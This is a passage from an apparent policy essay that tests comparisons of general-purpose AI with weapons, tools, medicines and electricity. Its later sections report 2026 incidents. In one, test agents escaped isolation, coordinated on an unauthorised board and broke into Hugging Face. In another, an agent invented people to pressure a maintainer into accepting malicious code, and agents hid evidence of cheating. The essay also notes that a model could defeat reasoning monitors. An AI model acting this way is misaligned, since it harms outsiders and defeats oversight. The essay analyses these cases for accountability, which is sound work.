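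Anthropic and OpenAI had taken some action by the end of November. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had been working inside Anthropic since mid-October. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Yet the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") notes that both companies continued to release frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it first sold shares to the public.

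Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei, the company's head, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore voluntarily waiting about a sixth to a quarter as long as he thinks every company should have to. The gap is a rough measure of how much competition reduces caution. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't always punish restraint, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

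Some politicians want to make the first premise false by law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He may be right, but whether a halt is feasible depends partly on what the leading companies support. If a company opposed every workable limit and then said someone else would build the system anyway, it would be helping to make its own premise true.

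## Where the comparison with weapons fails

Some moral conclusions about weapons do not apply to general-purpose AI, because the rules for weapons developed around things that an army owns, aims and fires. This weakens the argument that, because many governments have already given up poison gas, germ weapons and landmines, perhaps they should also give up superintelligent AI if it could do as much damage.

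### How the law judges a weapon

The law of armed conflict forbids some weapons because of what they are. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law quotes general prohibitions on weapons that by nature cause superfluous injury and on weapons that are by nature indiscriminate. The first kind includes weapons that wound mainly with fragments X-rays can't detect. The fragments make a soldier harder to treat without putting him out of action any sooner. A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can aim it at a specific military target, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires.

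Most weapons pass both tests, and the law then regulates how people use them. A soldier may fire a rifle at an enemy but not into a crowd of civilians. *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, covers attacks that are indiscriminate because of the weapon and those that nobody directed at a military target.

Treaties can also ban a whole class of weapon. The main examples cover biological weapons (1972), chemical weapons (1993) and anti-personnel mines (1997). Under customary law, which binds states without a treaty, an army may lay mines if it takes particular care to protect civilians and makes the mines harmless after the fighting. A state bound by the 1997 treaty may not use anti-personnel mines, however careful its army is. The ban rules out a few uses that might have hurt no civilian, but it also prevents commanders from justifying the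 use of these mines by arguing that they took enough care.

Jackson and colleagues interpret these three bans as based on the view that some risks are intolerable however well people manage them. But the law bans few weapons in all circumstances, according to Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation.

### Reviewing a new weapon

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to decide, before using a new weapon, whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) sets out the steps of this review. Reviewers first check whether any rule bans that kind of weapon. If none does, they ask whether its normal or expected use would break the general rules. Where no rule applies, they consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

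Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions. For example, they might approve a bomb with a very wide blast for use in a desert but not in a town. They don't have to foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

In practice, the reviews are a weaker safeguard than they sound. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). Most reviews are also secret.

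Buchan thinks a review must cover AI that helps an army choose its targets, even if a human makes the final decision, but not AI that only helps a ship navigate. Reviewers may find such targeting systems hard to judge, because a system may do well in tests for reasons its developers can't explain, and it may go on learning after the review. An enemy could also alter a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military vehicle. Reviewers might then restrict the system to defence or to predictable surroundings. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons that work in opaque ways may be indiscriminate by nature.

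These rules suit AI that an army builds into its weapons. They have little to say about a company that releases a chatbot.

### What the judgements assume

When people judge a weapon, they usually assume that it is a distinct object and that inspectors can count how many exist. They assume that it exists to do harm and that someone uses it on a particular occasion with an aim. Those who want to ban it also assume that the world would lose little without it.

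A general-purpose AI system is not a distinct object in the way a weapon is, because its dangerous capabilities can't be separated from the rest. Klyman and Piliero (2024) contrast it with nuclear technology in *AI and the A-bomb*. Nuclear power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can check whether uranium is being enriched beyond the level needed for power. But the same AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

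Chemicals raise a similar problem, which the 1993 treaty solves by looking at purpose. The OPCW, which oversees the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can justify holding a tank of chlorine, but not a tank of nerve agent. Quantity is much less informative for AI, because a single copy of a model can serve a hospital and a criminal in the same hour.

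Chemical weapons can be counted and destroyed. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention explains in *Information About the Convention* that members had to destroy theirs under inspection within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, with a possible extension to 2012. But a company that deletes an AI model can't prove that nobody has a copy. Once people have downloaded a model, they can also remove its safeguards by training it a little further.

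The act of use is easy to identify when a pilot drops a bomb. With AI, a developer decides once to release a system, and millions of people then each decide what to do with it. Some of them have harmful aims, but a system can also do damage that no user wanted, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A landmine also explodes without anyone choosing the victim, but someone laid it to injure people, whereas developers build general-purpose AI systems to write, calculate and program.

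When a weapon is given up, usually only its owner loses much. The same authority's *Fundamental Provisions* points out that the chemical weapons treaty leaves peaceful chemistry alone and even requires members to encourage it. A ban on general-purpose AI, however, would stop its useful work along with the dangerous work.

| Assumption | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
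| A distinct object | Yes | Partly: a vaccine laboratory and an attacker may want the same germ | No: one model does harmless and harmful work |
| A countable stock | Yes | Hardly: a small sample can grow into a large one | Not the copies, though inspectors can count large groups of chips |
| An identifiable act of use | Yes | In an attack, though it may look like a natural outbreak | For a single request, but not for a release |
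| A user with an aim | Yes | In an attack, but not in a laboratory accident | Sometimes |
| Harm as the purpose | Yes, or the threat of harm | Only if someone is making a weapon | Rarely |
| Little lost by giving it up | Disputed, because owners value them as a deterrent | Little for germ weapons, much for research | No |

Pathogens are the closer match, because they too can multiply, escape by accident and serve good purposes. Klyman and Piliero suggest requiring developers to assess risks in advance, as laboratories do before dangerous experiments on pathogens. They admit that the biological weapons treaty has no inspection agency. An important difference is that a laboratory can study a virus usefully without releasing it, whereas most of a general-purpose AI system's value depends on people outside the developer being able to use it.

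### What changes morally

The case for banning landmines can rest on the people they maim, because landmines have no medical use. General-purpose AI might save patients who would otherwise die, and anyone who wants to ban it has to account for them. A ban may still be justified if the danger is great enough, or if narrower systems could help those patients nearly as well. A ban on superintelligence alone would be easier to defend, since people could keep the tools they already have. But calling AI a weapon is not enough to justify either ban.

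The standard of normal or expected use is also too lenient for a release. Suppose an assistant answers a billion requests a day, and one answer in a hundred million gives a criminal real help. Its normal use is innocent, so a reviewer who followed Article 36 might approve it, even though it would help criminals ten times a day. An army can reasonably set aside some misuse of its rifles because it trains its soldiers and can punish them. A developer has much less control over its customers, so it should judge a release by the total effect of all the uses it can foresee, as a legislature does when it raises a speed limit.

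A rule about purpose, or a constraint that forbids only intentional harm, would not cover accidents. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A ban on chemical weapons would not have prevented it, since nobody had used one. An AI treaty with the same structure would not cover a developer that carelessly lost control of a system it had built to write software.

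Deterrence is the least useful part of the comparison. During the Cold War, each superpower had reason not to attack because it expected the other to strike back. The threat of retaliation may not stop a terrorist who is willing to die, and it can't stop a developer from unknowingly making a mistake. It is even less clear how anyone would threaten an AI system. A system that acted to avoid being switched off might respond to the threat of shutdown, but only while people could still carry it out.

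### What researchers take from nuclear history

Most writers who compare AI with weapons have nuclear weapons in mind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address.

Some researchers study the years when physicists could foresee the bomb but nobody had regulated it. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers shouldn't plan to do most of their safety work just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time. Others study the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The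 lesson for AI is that rivals are unlikely to accept a plan that preserves one country's lead.

Most papers on rivalry between states agree that AI development as a whole isn't an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. A state that tried to gain dominance through superintelligence would expect its rivals to attack the computers it needed. That threat could deter a government, but it would not make the AI system itself safer.

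Another group of works discusses international agreements, often including an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. The most recent works cover domestic safety rules. Some propose requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below a set level, as nuclear operators must. Others borrow from nuclear liability law, which requires the operator to carry insurance and pay for an accident up to a limit.

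The critics Hatz cites object that AI is general-purpose, consists of software that is hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably. Private companies do much of the work, and experts disagree about the danger, whereas governments did not doubt that the bomb was dangerous after Hiroshima.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing strategy, helps them avoid policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. Researchers can still learn from a nuclear policy that would not work for AI if they understand why it would not.

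This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but not of treating AI as a weapon. A diplomat can learn about mistrust from the Baruch Plan whether or not AI resembles a bomb. But the argument that developing AI is wrong because developing nuclear weapons is wrong works only if the two are alike in whatever makes the weapons wrong. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy but either did not examine a nuclear case in enough depth or made no recommendations. The 43 works therefore come mostly from people who found the comparison worth pursuing, so they are weak evidence of how useful it is.

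### Controlling who has it

The strongest practical criticism concerns non-proliferation, the effort to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the present non-proliferation system as an export cartel. The system works because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can supply.

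AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold. The closest is the advanced chip, since one Taiwanese company makes most of the best ones with machines from a single Dutch supplier. But smugglers have reportedly taken many restricted chips to China, other manufacturers may catch up, and better programming lets developers do more with fewer chips. Once a company has trained a model, anyone with a copy can share it.

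The value of AI also rises gradually, since a slightly better model is usually only slightly more useful, whereas even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. According to AI Frontiers, superintelligence might give its owner a lasting advantage, but this is unproven. AI Frontiers recommends working through bodies that set standards for particular uses, such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

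These points are strong objections to keeping AI within a few countries forever, but weaker objections to slowing its spread. AI Frontiers itself says that export controls can gain time, and the delay may be worthwhile if researchers use it to find out which systems are dangerous.

It also argues that AI is only one of several things that make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction. Having more physicists is another, and nobody regulates physics degrees like weapons. But a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help. A model that could give the same help could give it to thousands of people at once.

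### A nuclear winter

*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, compares AI to a nuclear winter rather than a nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. AI already spreads disinformation and distrust, and the effects could build on one another in ways that are hard to predict. The paper objects to a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of leading figures in AI, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It argues that this ranking encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

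The comparison with nuclear winter suits the slow collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, and it draws attention to people who suffer from a conflict they had no part in. But a nuclear winter would begin with a missile launch. The decline that CISAC fears could come from everyday products, in which case there would be no attack to forbid.

### What can still be borrowed

Nuclear weapons remain a good comparison for the scale of the harm. If an AI system killed hundreds of millions of people, most of them would be bystanders in other countries, as in a nuclear war. That risk is a reason for strict limits whether or not anyone calls the system a weapon.

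The danger is also shared, which has helped rivals to cooperate before. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that in the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent this, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Rivals have a similar reason to cooperate against an AI that could escape control, as Häggström said of China, but only if they believe the danger is real.

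In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), Eoin McNamara suggests that one power could begin with a voluntary restraint and press others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to do so, partly because it is behind in AI. It would therefore give up less by going first, but its restraint would also be less effective, since the most dangerous systems would probably be elsewhere.

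Inspectors could verify some limits on AI. One study that Hatz reviews argues that an AI treaty might be no harder to verify than some nuclear treaties if inspectors concentrated on chips. But chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium. Counting chips also does little to control copies of a trained model once someone has released it. Verification therefore helps more with limiting the training of new systems than with recalling old ones.

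Eoin McNamara also hopes for a taboo like the one that shames governments for seeking nuclear weapons outside the treaty. But he recognises that AI is too broad for people to agree easily on what to condemn. A taboo would work better for a specific act, such as using AI to design a biological weapon, which some supporters of the call for red lines want to ban.

Klyman and Piliero likewise prefer limits on conduct to limits on the technology. An agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres near each other's ships without stopping either country from building warships. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise developers, but it would work only if someone could hold a powerful state responsible.

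Specific abilities can sometimes be treated like weapons even when the whole system can't. If a company trained a model only to design nerve agents, the arguments for banning chemical weapons would apply almost as strongly, because the model's purpose would be harm and the world would lose almost nothing without it. The case for banning an ability to break into computers is less clear, since defenders need it too. OpenAI's decision to give only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra resembles how a state controls access to explosives. Such a restriction works only if the company can keep the ability separate from the rest of the system and prevent anyone from stealing the model.

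For most AI releases, civil nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. A power station exists to do something useful, its operator doesn't want an accident, and people who live nearby face a danger they may not have chosen. British regulators ask whether the risk from each site is tolerable, not whether reactors are evil by nature. The same standard would still be justified for AI developers even if every objection to calling AI a weapon were right, although the risk from a general-purpose system is much harder to estimate.

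## Where the comparison with tools and licensed products fails

Knives, medicines and electricity kill people every year, yet few people think it is wrong to sell them. If general-purpose AI is similar enough to any of these, its developers could accept large harms on terms that people have long found reasonable.

### The maker of a knife

When someone commits murder with a kitchen knife, hardly anyone blames the manufacturer. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the usual explanation in *Causation in the Law* (1959). If a person freely, deliberately and knowingly uses something to do harm, the harm is his doing and not a consequence of what others did earlier to make it possible.

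People already accept limits to the principle. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man shouting that he will kill his wife shares the blame, because the shopkeeper could see what was likely to happen. If a knife snaps in normal use and injures a cook, the company that made it is responsible, since the cook did nothing wrong. The principle also fails when the user doesn't understand the danger. Since 1994, American rules have required manufacturers to make disposable lighters hard for small children to light, even though lighters aren't meant for children.

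Narayanan and Kapoor argue that trying to make an AI model that nobody can misuse is like trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They have a point, because the same output can be harmless or harmful. An email asking customers to confirm their address may come from a bank or a scammer, and nobody can tell which from the text alone.

A knife maker has no control over how a knife is used after it is sold, but a company that runs its model on its own computers takes part in every use. It receives each request, can refuse it, and can change the model overnight for all its customers. This makes it more like a pharmacist, who handles every prescription and is expected to notice a suspicious one. If a customer spends weeks asking for help with a nerve agent and the company's model keeps answering, the company can't say that it had no chance to stop him.

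A company that can check every request may still miss some criminals and block innocent users. Suppose again that an assistant answers a billion requests a day, ten of them from criminals. A filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks only one innocent request in 10,000 also turns away 100,000 innocent requests. That may be worth it if the nine people want to make a deadly virus, but not if they want to write insulting letters. How far the knife maker's defence still applies therefore depends on how bad the misuse would be and how easily the company could recognise it, and the defence is weakest for catastrophic misuse.

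A developer that publishes its model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run the model, gives up the power to monitor or refuse uses of it. The developer is then in much the same position as the knife maker. But it chose to give up that power, so its lack of control doesn't excuse harms it could foresee when it published. It may still have good reasons to publish. For example, Hugging Face's security team used open models of its own to investigate the July 2026 break-in, according to OpenAI (2026).

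### Why people trust medicines and aircraft

Approved medicines kill some of the patients who take them, and certified aircraft sometimes crash. People accept this partly because the approval process gives them reliable information about the danger.

Suppose 3,000 patients with high blood pressure take a new drug and it kills none of them. The manufacturer can be 95% confident that the drug kills fewer than about one patient in 1,000. This inference holds because the drug has a defined use, later patients resemble those in the trial, and one patient's bad reaction doesn't cause another's. If the trial missed something, the manufacturer can withdraw the drug. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. The withdrawal came late for many patients, but it protected future patients from that risk.

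Aircraft software also has to meet a demanding standard, which Levy and Perl describe as requiring manufacturers to show that the software does its job in all foreseeable conditions. They report that no commercial aircraft is known to have crashed because software certified to this standard failed. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, are consistent with this, because the software did what its specification required. The specification was dangerous, and every aircraft of that type shared it. Regulators could still prevent a third crash, because they knew where the aircraft were and could order airlines to stop flying them.

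A general-purpose AI system has no defined use, so testers can't know which conditions to cover. Levy and Perl cite research in which even minor changes in wording made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. Later users may also deliberately behave differently from the testers. Some spend weeks looking for a way around a model's safeguards, whereas patients don't try to make their blood-pressure pills more dangerous.

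Identical copies of a model can also fail together. A drug that kills one patient in 1,000 will probably kill someone in a large enough trial. But if a model works perfectly until a war breaks out, and then every copy fails, three million peacetime tests would not reveal the flaw. Copies can also influence one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, used an unauthorised message board in July 2026. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

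A developer can recall a model only while it controls every copy. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model involved and stopped its researchers from using it. This was enough only because OpenAI had never published the model's weights.

The comparison with medicines suits narrow systems much better. A model that only reads chest X-rays has a defined use, and a hospital can test it on patients like those it will serve.

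### Testing before release

Häggström has three objections to the tests developers run before releasing a model: the tests can't cover every situation, a model may deceive its testers, and the testers have to run the model before they know whether doing so is safe.

Researchers have made some progress on the problem of coverage. Levy and Perl's statistical method estimated failure rates with less than 1% error on networks of about 300 neurons, small enough that researchers can calculate the exact rate. But the method needs a fixed range of inputs, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that its statistical assumption doesn't hold for some systems, such as language models.

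The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes another proposal, to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Two agents may both succeed 90% of the time, but one always fails at the same kind of task while the other fails at random. A buyer can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it can't do. Neither measurement would show what an agent does in untested situations.

Testers can partly guard against deception by reading a model's written reasoning instead of relying on its score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the system after learning what the agents did, so it knew what to look for. Greenblatt reports that some agents tried to hide evidence of cheating, though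 they rarely seemed to want to deceive people. A model that learned to leave its plans out of its written reasoning would defeat this kind of monitoring.

The objection that testing is itself dangerous grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the company had released the main model involved. The critics in Breakthrough Journal compare such tests to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out when it will fail. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. An OpenAI finding gives this view some support. The instructions and software the company uses for customers can make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the same kind of test.

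But test pilots know the danger and agree to it, and engineers try to keep prototypes away from towns. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Stricter isolation would protect outsiders better, but it may make a test less realistic. Britain's AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

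Aviation also relies on independent investigators. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to let outside researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether its safeguards had worked, which air-accident investigators would be unlikely to leave out.

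### Electricity and normal technology

Electricity has killed many people through shocks and fires, but it spread slowly enough for others to learn from the accidents. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, and the United States had a national wiring code by 1897. Only about half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* counts even electricity and the internet as normal, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as "a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them happen at different speeds. Before a hospital can replace its doctors with a better model, it has to test the model, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators, and it may discover problems along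 the way.

They also doubt that superintelligence, as usually described, is a coherent idea. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which is society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them. They warn that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, if only a few licensed companies could build AI, their owners might become even richer while everyone else paid more.

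As a legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review, this argument against regulation doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. The thesis also doesn't depend on the latest news. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that people accepted it because GPT-5 had disappointed them. By the same reasoning, one alarming incident doesn't refute the thesis.

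However, the view can justify tolerating large harms only if they arrive gradually and people can still change course. Like a staged release, slow adoption limits harms that grow with the number of users. It doesn't protect against a system that does damage before anyone adopts it. OpenAI, for example, never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Criminals may also adopt a new system faster than hospitals do, because they don't need a regulator's approval.

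Adapting to a technology can also mean getting used to the deaths it causes. According to Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to the car, among other technologies. Cars have become much safer, but people still die in them every day.

Since nobody knows whether AI will be a normal technology, it makes sense to prefer policies that work either way. Better computer security and hospitals that can function without their software are useful whether the danger comes from an AI system, a criminal or a storm. But resilience alone can't address the risk of extinction, because nobody could recover from it.

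### When no user intended the harm

All three comparisons assume that people decide how to use the technology. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online, shared what they had learned and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed". The agents were trying to pass the test, but the break-in didn't improve their scores. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who studied the attack and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

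Later that month, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

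AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, and most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the exercise doesn't show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. AISI also doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions were real. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". Like a genie granting a wish, the agent pursues the goal it was given by means that the person who gave it never chose.

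The knife maker's defence requires someone who freely chose to do harm, and in these cases no human did. Blaming the AI agents instead wouldn't help the victims, since software has no money to pay them. Philosophers also disagree about whether software could ever be morally responsible. Even if it could, the developer might still be at fault, just as a bank that ignored warnings about an employee is still at fault when he steals.

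The Blog of the APA (2025), summarising Matthew Da Silva's work on "responsibility gaps", argues that control over a harm, the relevant knowledge and a reasonable alternative don't disappear just because several parties were involved. Such gaps arise when no single party seems to have had all three, so it may seem that nobody is responsible.

OpenAI appears to meet all three conditions. It trained the models and designed the test, so it had control at the start. It also had relevant knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs of trouble, and OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. OpenAI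 also had an alternative, since it already monitored its models' reasoning in many other settings and could have done so here.

If the critics in Breakthrough Journal are right that training rewarded the agents for cheating, OpenAI bears more responsibility, because it trained them.

Responsibility for the AISI incident is more divided. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but AISI chose the settings, and in some runs its faulty instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. It also had a recent reason to check its precautions, because the incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the Hugging Face attack. On legal liability, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) cites the law professor Anat Lior, who thinks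 leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while those who host or deploy a model may deserve a share.

An ordinary customer usually bears much less responsibility. A cook decides what to cut with a knife, but someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight doesn't choose how it searches, and nobody would expect her to tell it not to break into the airline's computers. She would share the blame if she knew the agent had done this before, or if she told it to succeed by any means.

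Developers can be responsible for a kind of harm they know an agent might cause, even though they can't predict everything it will do. Similarly, an owner who knows their dog bites doesn't need to know whom it will bite to be responsible. Before 2026, a developer could perhaps have claimed that an attack on strangers was too unlikely to plan for. That claim is much weaker now that OpenAI and AISI have published their reports.

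Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that resilience limited the damage in both cases. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion, and a careful maintainer kept the malicious code out. But AISI says the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. The people who prevented worse harm had neither created the danger nor agreed to face it. A developer that relies on strangers to stop its agents owes them at least a prompt warning and help with the cost of defending themselves.
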